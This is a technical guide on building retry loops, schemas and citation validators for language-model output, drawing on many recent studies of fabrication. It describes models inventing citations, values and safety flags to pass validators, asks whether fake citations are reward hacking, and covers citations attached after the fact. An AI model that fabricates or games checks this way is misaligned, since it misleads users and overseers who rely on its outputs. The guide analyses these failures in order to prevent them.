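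*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model was right to refuse a question by asking it again with a prompt that removes the option to abstain, then grading the answer. A retry loop that treats refusals as format errors forces an answer in much the same way, but passes it to the next program as data instead of grading it.

### A schema before and after

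The first schema below follows the fields in Usman's ticket test.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_sentiment": {"type": "string",
      "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "frustrated"]},
    "main_complaints": {"type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 1},
    "representative_quote": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["customer_sentiment", "main_complaints",
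               "representative_quote"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The rewritten version gives every field a way to be empty and adds two more.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_words": {"type": "string",
      "enum": ["present", "missing"]},
    "customer_sentiment": {"type": "string",
      "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "frustrated",
               "insufficient_evidence"]},
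    "main_complaints": {"type": ["array", "null"],
      "items": {"type": "string"}},
    "representative_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "missing_reason": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["customer_words", "customer_sentiment",
               "main_complaints", "representative_quote",
               "missing_reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

All the keys are still required, which is useful because, as dottxt's *Optional vs null* explains, an absent key means that nobody asked, while null means that somebody asked and the answer is unknown. With the minimum length removed, the list of complaints can also be empty when the customer had none, which the old schema could not express. The quote field could have stayed plain text, since GPT-5.5 answered honestly there, but a program can count nulls more easily than it can recognize every way of writing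 "no quote available".

The new first field makes the model state whether the evidence exists before it fills in anything else. OpenAI's structured mode generates keys in the order the schema lists them, so this field has to come first in the schema. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested a similar idea on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 688 queries for which a software tool returned nothing usable. With a typical operator's prompt, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, nearly always because they stated a value the tool's result did not support. Adding an instruction to verify the result lowered this to 6.54%, and requiring the model to write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before its answer lowered it to 0.87%. Sethi and colleagues tried the status line on only one model, so it may not help with the small models that ignored Usman's escape values.

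In the same experiment, dishonest answers under the operator's prompt fell to zero when the tool reported its own error, but reached 45.3% when it reported success and returned a redacted value. If a program can detect that a ticket has no transcript, it should therefore state this in the prompt or, better, fill in the missing values itself and skip the model call.

The validator must also check that when `customer_words` is "missing", the sentiment is "insufficient_evidence" and the complaints and quote are null. If an output fails this check, the loop should send it to a person, because a retry could pass just as easily by changing "missing" to "present" as by correcting the other fields.

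Some developers prefer a separate form for refusing the whole record. Instructor's *Handling Missing Data* wraps the record in an object with an optional result, an error flag and a message. A reply in the developer thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, about a required email field filled with junk, recommends letting the model return either the normal record or an "insufficient_info" record. OpenAI doesn't allow such a choice at the top level of a schema, so it has to go inside a field. Refusing the whole record suits tickets with no transcript, but it's a poor fit for an invoice on which only the total is illegible.

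### Testing whether the model uses the escape value

An escape value that the model never uses changes nothing, so the team should test it before relying on it. The test needs real documents with the relevant passage removed, to measure how often the model invents an answer, and the same documents intact, to measure how often it declines when it shouldn't. The documents should come from the team's own domain, given Sonnet's opposite results on crowds and customers. The sample also has to be reasonably large, because 40 trials without an invented answer, as with Haiku, are still consistent with a rate of up to 9%.

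The intact documents matter because retrying can increase the share of escape values even when the answer is there. Suppose the model returns the escape value for 5% of answerable tickets and answers the rest, and a quotation rule rejects 40% of the answers but never the escape value. With blind retries, about 8% of accepted outputs will be escape values, and that share grows as the quotation rule gets stricter.

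If the model rarely uses the escape value on the documents with passages removed, the team can try the status field, change the model, or compare each value with the source text.

### Ending the loop and counting missing answers

The loop in the first section could end in success or failure. It needs a third outcome, accepting a missing answer without retrying. This should cover the escape values and any structured refusal the schema allows. The program should also check for refusals outside the schema. OpenAI, for example, puts safety refusals in a separate field, so a loop that parses only the main content could mistake one for broken output.

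*Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) describes a system that combines the conclusions of several debating models and allows three retries to remove unsupported statements. If the result still falls short, the system returns a JSON report listing the unresolved claims and the sources that seem to conflict. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) gives some idea of how such an option helps agents that work unattended. In one comparison, its design stopped with an "honest stall" in 745 of 750 runs and fabricated a result in 5, while a rival design produced 253 confident wrong answers. An audit of the agent's work forced many of those stalls, so permission to stop doesn't explain all of the difference. A system that stalls 99% of the time also gets little done, though someone can at least see which tasks remain.

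The statistics should report missing answers separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents lack the requested value, and a model gets 95% of the available values right. Under the new schema, it declines to answer for 80 of those 100 documents and wrongly declines for 20 of the other 900.

| Outcome | Old schema | New schema |
|---|---|---|
| Right value | 855 | 836 |
| Wrong value, though the document has the right one | 45 | 44 |
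| Invented value for something the document lacks | 100 | 20 |
| Missing answer, correctly | 0 | 80 |
| Missing answer, wrongly | 0 | 20 |

The number of wrong but valid values falls from 145 to 64, and the 20 wrongly missing answers are at least easy to find. A dashboard that tracks only the share of filled fields would show a drop from 100% to 90%, and somebody might mistake this for a problem and make the fields strict again.

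Two benchmarks, both named *ExtractBench*, make similar distinctions. *ExtractBench* (2026), published in February, separates omissions from hallucinations because they cause different harm later on. *ExtractBench* (2026), published in July, gives credit for a correct null and counts an invented value against both precision and recall. It treats an absent key as a null, which is reasonable for scoring but would hide the difference between declining to give a value and skipping the field.

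The log should also record which part of the system produced each missing answer. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines 34 claims that a fact-checking system built on a 9-billion-parameter model had wrongly labelled "not enough information". In 33 cases the model had all the evidence it needed. It abstained in 15 of these, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that the validation rules overturned. One claim said that Labor Day was incapable of honoring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. The validator found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

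## Writing citation rules: format, existence and support

A required citation carries the same risk as any other required field, because a model with no source can invent one. Unlike a customer's mood, though, a source leaves a record that a program can look up. A citation rule can check any of the following, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The sentence has a citation.
2. The citation is well formed.
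3. Its link or identifier resolves, meaning that a web server or registry returns something for it.
4. The title and authors match the record found there.
5. The model opened the page.
6. The page supports the sentence.
7. The sentence came from the page and not from the model's memory.

### One false sentence against seven checks

Suppose a draft falsely says that moving nurses to twelve-hour shifts doubled medication errors, when the main study of the subject found no change. (Both the claim and the study are invented for this example.) A loop applies the checks in order, and after each rejection the model makes the smallest change that will pass.

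| Check | What the program needs | Smallest change that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Citation present | The draft | Add any reference |
| Well formed | The draft | Fix the punctuation, fill in missing fields |
| Link or identifier resolves | A web server or registry | Use an identifier that exists, even another paper's |
| Title and authors match | The registry's record | Copy the details of a real paper, such as the shift study |
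| Page opened | The log of the model's tool calls | Open the study's page |
| Page supports the sentence | The text of the page | Correct the sentence, or cite a page that makes the same mistake |
| Sentence came from the page | The model's answers when someone alters the page | Write from the page |

The false sentence survives unchanged until the support check, the first to compare it with the source. It could even pass all seven checks. For example, if the model copied the claim that errors doubled from a careless blog post, the false sentence would have a correct citation.

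### Invented references in perfect format

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and identifier. The models had no web search. A program then looked for each title in four indexes and checked whether the identifier led to the same paper.

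Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model, and was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was itself invented. Some passages may therefore have had no obvious real paper to cite, which would make the task harder than ordinary writing.

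A rule requiring only that the model give some reference would have passed 98.3% of these responses. A rule requiring a real title and an identifier that leads to that paper would have passed 30.9%. If the journal, year and authors also had to match, 14.9% would have passed.

In another 12% of responses, the title was real but the model gave no identifier that led to the paper. One model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. A rule that only tests whether identifiers resolve would accept that reference. When title and identifier agreed, the author list was right in only 51.7% of cases. In the rest, the model typically got the first author right and invented the coauthors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers almost equally often (78% and 77%), but Opus named the authors correctly in 79% of those references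 and Sonnet in 29%.

Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were invented. If a loop treated each refusal as a missing citation and retried until it got one, the share of requests answered with an invented reference would rise from 10% to about 21%, or higher if Opus tends to decline the passages for which it would otherwise invent one.

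Rules about dates can be just as uninformative. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) put 144 research questions to Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, again without search. Each model answered under a plain prompt and four others, which added a range of publication dates, a survey-style structure, an instruction not to claim access to training documents, or all three. A program checked the 17,443 resulting references against two scholarly indexes and confirmed at most 47.5% of them for any combination of model and prompt.

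The date range lowered the share of references that the program could confirm more than any other single constraint did, from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Yet at most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the range, so a validator that checked only dates and format would have passed nearly all of them, even though few could be confirmed. The range usually covered about five recent years, from which these models had memorized the least. These are old models, but any model without search would have trouble citing works too recent for it to have memorized.

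### Deciding what counts as a match

A program that looks up references has to tolerate typing errors, abbreviated journal names and papers that changed title before publication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* gives a workable sequence. Its audit first resolves the DOI, a permanent identifier for scholarly works, and compares the registered title with the cited one. For preprints, it also tries the title of the first version. It searches two indexes by title or full citation only if the identifiers fail to confirm the reference. It saves every response so that rerunning the audit on the same evidence gives the same verdicts.

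The program also needs a threshold for how closely titles must match. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept a reference if its title is more than 90% similar to one they can find. In real papers, 0.4% of references failed this test, compared with 50.3% of those written by 13 language models.

A threshold that good can still produce mostly false alarms when nearly every reference is real. The same team ran its program on 2.2 million references in published computer science papers and got 2,530 flags. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the flagged references by hand and confirmed that 739 (29%) were invalid. A loop whose model copies references from a search tool could have a similar share of false alarms, and each one may lead the model to replace a good source.

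Researchers disagree about how many fields have to match. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies a reference as fake if the title, authors, identifier, venue or year is inconsistent with the record, after allowing for variant names and for preprints that later appeared in journals. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) requires at least two wrong fields when a similar paper exists, to avoid false accusations against the published papers it names.

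The stricter rule is practical in a loop, and often requires no retries. Once the program has found the right paper, it can replace the authors, journal and year the model wrote with those in the index. Topaz and colleagues recommend something similar, and it would remove most invented coauthors.

Zhao, Tang and Qian's program left 36% to 61% of references unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. When they checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were invented, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain. A validator should therefore mark unresolved references as unverified and leave them for a person to check, because passing them would let in many invented ones.

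### Broken links from models that can search

Models with web search also cite pages that don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten commercial systems, including chat models with search and two deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. If a link failed to load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They classified the link as stale if they found a copy and as hallucinated if they didn't. Because the archive is incomplete, some pages classified as hallucinated may have existed.

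Between 5% and 18% of each system's links failed to load, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest hallucination rate, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's agent had one of the lowest, at 3.5%. For four of OpenAI's search models, every dead link was hallucinated, which suggests that they sometimes made up addresses instead of copying them from search results.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that reports whether a link is live, stale or probably invented, and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool helped GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, much less. It kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its links were still bad after as many as 14 rounds.

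The experiment tested only whether pages exist, so it can't show whether the replacement pages supported the answers any better. Some of the improvement may also have come from giving fewer links. With the tool, GPT-5.1 gave 11.1 links per question, compared with 46.4 in the researchers' main survey, though the set-ups also differed in other ways.

Link rules can also reject good sources. Many academic publishers block automated requests, and such refusals made up 6.6% to 17.0% of each model's links in the larger of the two datasets. When Rao and colleagues tried refused links in a real browser, 99.7% worked. A loop that accepts only pages a program can load would therefore favour pages that load easily over journal articles. Their tool labels blocked and ambiguous pages "unknown", a category that held 10% to 20% of the links in the correction experiment.

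### What happens when a prompt demands citations

A minimum number of citations is easy to require, but the requirement may cause the errors that existence rules are meant to catch. Naboulsi (2026) tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones, and a third had none. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods before querying any model.

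The main experiment used twelve versions of three open-weight models. Three were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other nine had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. None of the twelve could search. The table shows the estimated share of responses with at least one invented citation.

| | Plain question | Asked for at least two citations |
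|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The request raised the rate by 39.5 percentage points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models, an interaction of 47.8 points. Adding three more models reduced the interaction to 41.5 points. The base models mostly stopped citing anything, so their lower rate isn't a sign of honesty. One of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the post-trained models, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. The rise in post-trained models, the kind people use in retry loops, is the robust result.

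Asking for citations might lead to more errors simply because it produces longer answers, so Naboulsi included a prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models invented citations in 45.5% of those responses, 28.4 percentage points lower than when asked for citations. The gap was 12.6 points under the original checking procedure, which accepted too many citations as real. Length explains part of the rise in invented citations, but the request itself adds to it by either measure.

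Part of the remaining effect comes from the number of citations, which the request raised from an average of 0.87 to 1.48 per response. With that number held fixed, the interaction is much smaller but remains. This makes little practical difference to someone writing a rule, because a minimum count would produce both effects.

Naboulsi asked whether this was reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. If training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced, post-training should have increased invention most on questions with obscure sources, where there is most to gain from faking one. Instead, invention rose for all three kinds of question, and across fifteen models the estimated increase was slightly smaller for obscure sources. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven". A model that obeys a request for sources without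 being able to look any up would behave the same way, whatever training had rewarded. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

In another of Naboulsi's tests, a simple scoring model given only surface features of citations scored post-trained answers higher 86% of the time. That advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the model had been rewarding quantity, as a validator rule that counts citations does.

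The absolute rates are approximate because a language model judged most of the citations, and the only human labels for checking it came from Naboulsi. The study tested no closed models and did not involve retrying answers. Still, a loop that rejects every uncited answer repeats the demand for a citation each time, so the risk seems likely to grow with the number of attempts. Telling the models in the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than citing wrongly reduced the share of responses with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. A rule can likewise permit uncited sentences by accepting "no source found" in place of a citation.

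### Working links to pages that don't support the sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether links work, whether the linked pages are relevant and whether they support the text. They gave 14 models a search tool and research questions from a pool of 130. A parser paired the sentences in each report with their citations, and a program fetched every cited page. A language model then judged whether the page covered the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The paper calls the second of these judgments factual accuracy, but it measures citation support, because the judge compares each sentence only with the cited page.

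| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
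| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A rule that rejects dead links could barely improve citation support for the stronger models. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, but more than half of its citations lacked support. Rejecting every dead link from Gemini 3.1 Pro would have raised support among the remaining citations from 48.5% to at most 51.5%.

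More searching lowered support scores. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score dropped from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%, though at least 92% of links worked at every setting. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, which is plausible. But the scoring may exaggerate the decline, because the parser applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A long report that cites once per paragraph would lose points even if each citation supported the sentence it follows. Either way, a rule that demands more sources encourages more searching, which went with lower support in this study.

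A related problem in newer systems is that they cite pages without opening them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A search tool usually returns a title and an excerpt, so a model can cite a page without having read the rest. A program can detect this from the log of tool calls without judging the content, so a rule that requires opening each cited page is one of the easier useful rules to implement. The rule will reject some citations where the excerpt was enough to support the claim.

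A model can open a page and still summarize it unfairly. Singha Roy and colleagues had one model-based agent search each report's sources for evidence supporting its main conclusions, and another search for evidence against them. A judge model then rated how far each conclusion overstated the evidence. Depending on the benchmark, the judge rated 23% to 32% of Luna's conclusions as materially overstated, compared with 45% to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's.

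In one example, a report concluded that a newer image-generation method was more promising than an established one. A paper it cited showed the newer method doing better in human ratings, but a table in the same paper showed it doing worse on an automatic test. A yes-or-no support check could pass the report's conclusion because part of the paper supports it.

A claim can also lose its support inside the system that writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems whose agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the text. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or relying on a note that never had one.

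These findings suggest checking citations at each handover, while the right source is still known. When a validator rejects an uncited sentence in the final report, the model may have to guess its source. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original excerpts in place of other agents' notes. The two changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5 percentage points.

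### Citations attached after the answer

Even a citation that supports its sentence can misrepresent where the sentence came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced it. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies two documents, one saying that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. The model may write "Berlin" from memory and then look for something to cite, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. If it cites the first document, its output is identical to that of a model that used the document. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is also incorrect. They estimated that post-rationalization affected up to 57% of citations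 in their experiment.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with better controls on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The model answered each question from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

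The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. These rates are far below the earlier study's 57%, but that study used a much larger model and counted only answers that repeated the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan also show how easily such tests mislead. In one variant, the model had cited the passage in every case before the alteration, so the 79% to 90% citation rate afterwards does not show that the alteration attracted citations.

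They also tested three search agents built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points. A loop that checks only whether the final answer is right likewise does not select for citing the page the model used.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the supplied passages with a false one. If the model still gave the original fact, it must have relied on memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the remembered claims carried a citation, about the same as for claims that came from the passages.

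Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect the remembered claims with a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, a common way to automate support checks. It did no better than chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 remembered claims, but for 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. A simpler rule, requiring any number or date in the sentence to appear in the cited passage, would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

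That rule catches a remembered fact only when it disagrees with the page, which is when it is most likely to mislead a reader. A later section covers tools that make more flexible comparisons.

For most loops, provenance (whether the model consulted the source) matters less than support, because someone who follows a citation wants to find the claim there. Provenance matters more when the citation is supposed to explain a decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which examines legal reasoning by language models, points out that a model can name a real and accurate authority even when its verdict doesn't depend on it. A model can also invent a citation while its verdict follows the actual law, and an existence rule would then reject a correct verdict.

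### What existence rules remove

Retrying can produce text that passes rules on the presence, number, format and dates of citations without making any of its sentences more accurate. Rules that check whether a source exists do remove errors such as invented works, dead links, identifiers that belong to other papers and made-up coauthors. These rules are useful because nobody can check a claim against a source that doesn't exist. Whether the text also becomes more accurate depends on what the model is allowed to change after a rejection.

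If the model is allowed to replace only the reference, it can keep a false sentence and give it a more respectable source. The report on Roman concrete in the first section went wrong in a similar way. The loop should treat a sentence and its citation as a pair. When the citation fails, the model can delete both or submit a new pair, which must pass a new support check. Deleting favors drafts with fewer citations, as an earlier section showed, but it doesn't leave an unsupported sentence with a working link.

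A program can prevent most existence errors without any retries if the model has a search tool. The program keeps a numbered list of the pages the model has opened, lets the model cite only those numbers, and fills in titles, authors and links itself. Rao and colleagues propose a similar restriction for links. The model then cannot invent a link or a coauthor, so retries and human review can be used to check whether each page supports the sentence that cites it.

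## Retrying with the validator's error message

The false sentence about nurses' shifts in the previous section survived five checks because the model had been told which check it failed and changed only the text that check applied to. Feedback retries include this information, while blind retries don't even indicate that an earlier attempt failed. Stating the rule makes passing much easier, but the effect on accuracy depends on what the model edits.

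### Three edits to one rejected record

Suppose a hospital letter prescribes metoprolol, 25 mg twice a day, and doesn't say whether anyone checked the patient's allergies. A model has to turn the letter into a record. The validator accepts only certain abbreviations for frequency and requires the field "allergies checked" to be true. In its first attempt, the model misreads the dose as 50 mg, writes BD for "twice a day" where the rule requires BID, and sets the allergy field to false. The validator reports errors in the frequency and the allergy field, and the model tries again.

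| Field | First attempt | Retry | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | BD | BID | Same content in the required form |
| Dose | 50 mg | 25 mg | Better content |
| Allergies checked | false | true | An invention that passes |

The error message prompted the model to edit the frequency and the allergy field. It didn't mention the dose, so the model will correct the dose only if it happens to reread the letter. A new record that repeats the incorrect 50 mg will still pass validation.

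Research on repairing databases has terms for this difference. In *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models* (2025), a repair is valid if it removes the rule violation, and correct only if it matches the known right answer. A retry loop tests only whether the repair is valid. *A Formal Diagnostic Framework for Graph Repair Systems* (2025) adds that finding the correct repair often requires surrounding context or an expert.

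*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) shows how an error message can lead a model to invent a value. It tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on writing templates that set up servers on Amazon's cloud. The most common error was a parameter with no value. Sometimes the request hadn't supplied the value, such as an email address for notifications. After Amazon returned an error that the parameters "must have values", some models made up defaults. This often caused a new error because Amazon could tell that the named item didn't exist, though an invented email address would probably have passed.

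With feedback, the share of templates that deployed successfully rose from 24.6% on the first attempt to 74.8% within 15 attempts. But in a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the final templates had all the resources and settings that an engineer had listed for the request. The researchers didn't score the first attempts this way, so it is unknown whether the repairs changed that figure.

### From self-refinement to outside signals

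Having a model revise its own work became popular in 2023. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model criticizes its output and rewrites it over several rounds. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent keeps written notes on its failures and uses them in later trials. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when correcting it without outside information.

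*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect of self-correction varies by task, and separates tasks with explicit constraints, which a model can check its answer against, from tasks that need long reasoning. Models can also be trained to correct themselves. One example in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) is SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach correction over several turns. Even with high-quality outside feedback over several rounds, models in *Feedback Friction* (2025) levelled off below the accuracy they could theoretically have reached.

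Verma points out that a validation error is an outside signal because it names the field and the rule, so the finding by Huang and colleagues doesn't directly apply. That is right for the frequency in the hospital record. But an error message gives a signal only about what the validator checks, so the model gets none about the dose and has to notice its own mistake, which is the situation Huang and colleagues studied.

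A model may still lack the knowledge to act on the error message. In *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS* (2026), small models rewrote app interfaces for ArkUI, a framework they knew little about. With the first round of compiler feedback, they fixed the errors that required no knowledge of ArkUI. Most of the other errors persisted, and by the fifth round the models resubmitted exactly the same code in about half of their repair attempts.

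### Length errors hidden by code fences

Verma's study records in unusual detail what a feedback loop repairs. For each question, a model had to identify the people and things involved, gather facts and write an answer. Each step had its own schema, and the loop allowed up to three retries per step. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic made 3,997 attempts. Although 1,126 of these failed, 948 of 973 runs completed every step.

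None of Claude Haiku 4.5's 475 first attempts passed validation. The model had put every one inside a code fence, the marks that make text display as code, despite an instruction not to. After one error message, 240 passed, and a total of 451 eventually passed.

The remaining 24 all ended with a field that was too long. The field had been too long from the first attempt, but the fence kept the validator from parsing the output, so its message reported only a JSON syntax error. The model used some of its retries removing the fence, and in 23 of the 24 cases it received the length error only once before its last attempt.

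Verma suggests removing the fence first, validating what is inside, and sending the model any errors found there. The study didn't test this, but removing fences would at least have saved many retries, because 327 of the 681 fenced outputs across the models were valid once a program removed the fence.

Verma didn't measure whether the content was accurate or compare feedback with blind retries. Shortening an answer can change its facts, unlike removing a fence. Some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were up to 500 characters long, and the limit was 400. A model that has to cut a fifth of an answer may remove a condition that made it true, not just padding. When Verma rechecked Sonnet's stored outputs against higher limits, all 18 length failures passed. A team that doesn't need a tight limit can avoid these edits by raising it.

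### Clinical records and flags that must be true

The rules in the hospital example come from *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, in which Jianru Shen tested three small, older models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2 9B. Each model turned 320 clinical scenarios into records with diagnosis codes, procedure codes, doses and frequencies. Feedback raised the number of records that followed the schema from 854 (89.0%) to 950 (99.0%) out of 960.

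Shen classifies 96% of the initial failures as errors of representation, such as BD for BID or "CPT_74140" for the procedure code 74140. Correcting errors like these doesn't change the meaning, so much of the improvement was probably harmless. But the category includes every value that was outside a permitted list or didn't match a pattern, regardless of its meaning. One of Shen's examples, G0438, belongs to a different coding system, so the model would have to replace it with another code. The study didn't assess clinical correctness, and its validator would accept a well-formed code that doesn't exist.

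Some right answers could not pass. One record that still failed after all its retries gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, while the schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". The easiest edit that passes is changing the unit to "mg", which drops the patient's weight and the rate from the dose, so failing was safer than passing. The schema also doesn't allow the frequency "once a week", which is how people with arthritis take methotrexate. A record for that drug could pass only with a wrong frequency, and taking methotrexate daily can be fatal.

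The most worrying rule requires two safety flags, for allergy checks and drug-interaction screening, to be true. If the model returns false, the validator reports an invalid value, and the retry prompt includes the rule that the model broke. The system Shen describes doesn't consult an allergy record or an interaction database, so the model can pass by returning true even if no screening took place. Shen doesn't report how often a flag changed from false to true, so this may have been rare. But every record that passes has both flags set to true, so the flags can't show which patients were screened.

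The rule has a sensible purpose, since no prescription should go ahead without these checks. But a language model can't carry out a missing check by rewriting the record, so the screening software should set the flags, and any record with a flag set to false should go to a person.

### Messages that list the permitted values

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested what an error message should contain. Two models played 50 short text games in which they had to plan up to four commands, such as "open chest", to reach a goal. If a plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, with at most four calls per game. The table shows how many games each model won.

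| Feedback after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The game's original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Position of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus permitted commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus permitted commands, in labelled JSON fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from listing the permitted commands. Labelled fields worked about as well as prose, so developers don't need a special format for their error messages.

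The list did more to make plans legal than to make them win. When the message gave the permitted commands in prose, the number of Qwen's games that ended on an invalid command fell from 35 under the original message to 2, while wins rose by 21. Games that ended with neither a win nor an invalid command rose from 1 to 13 for Qwen and from 1 to 17 for Llama. Most of these were presumably legal plans that missed the goal.

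Ray and Goyal also ran Qwen on 15 programming problems, with one visible test for each and a full set of hidden tests. Its first answers passed all 15 visible tests, but one failed a hidden test. The loop had no error to send back for that program, so better messages couldn't help.

Listing the permitted values in the error message can also do harm. The only permitted value for the safety flags is "true", so the model can see from a clear message exactly what to assert. The list needs an honest option, such as "not checked".

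### Feedback compared with blind retries

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, compared the two kinds of retry directly. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to call software tools on tasks from two benchmarks, after changing the tools' descriptions, renaming or reordering their parameters, and adding similar tools as distractors. They checked each call against the correct one.

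| | DICE-BENCH (300 tasks) | BFCL (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Blind retry | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Told the call was invalid and given the tool names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| Shown the failed call, the errors and the tool's details | 81.3% | 79.5% |

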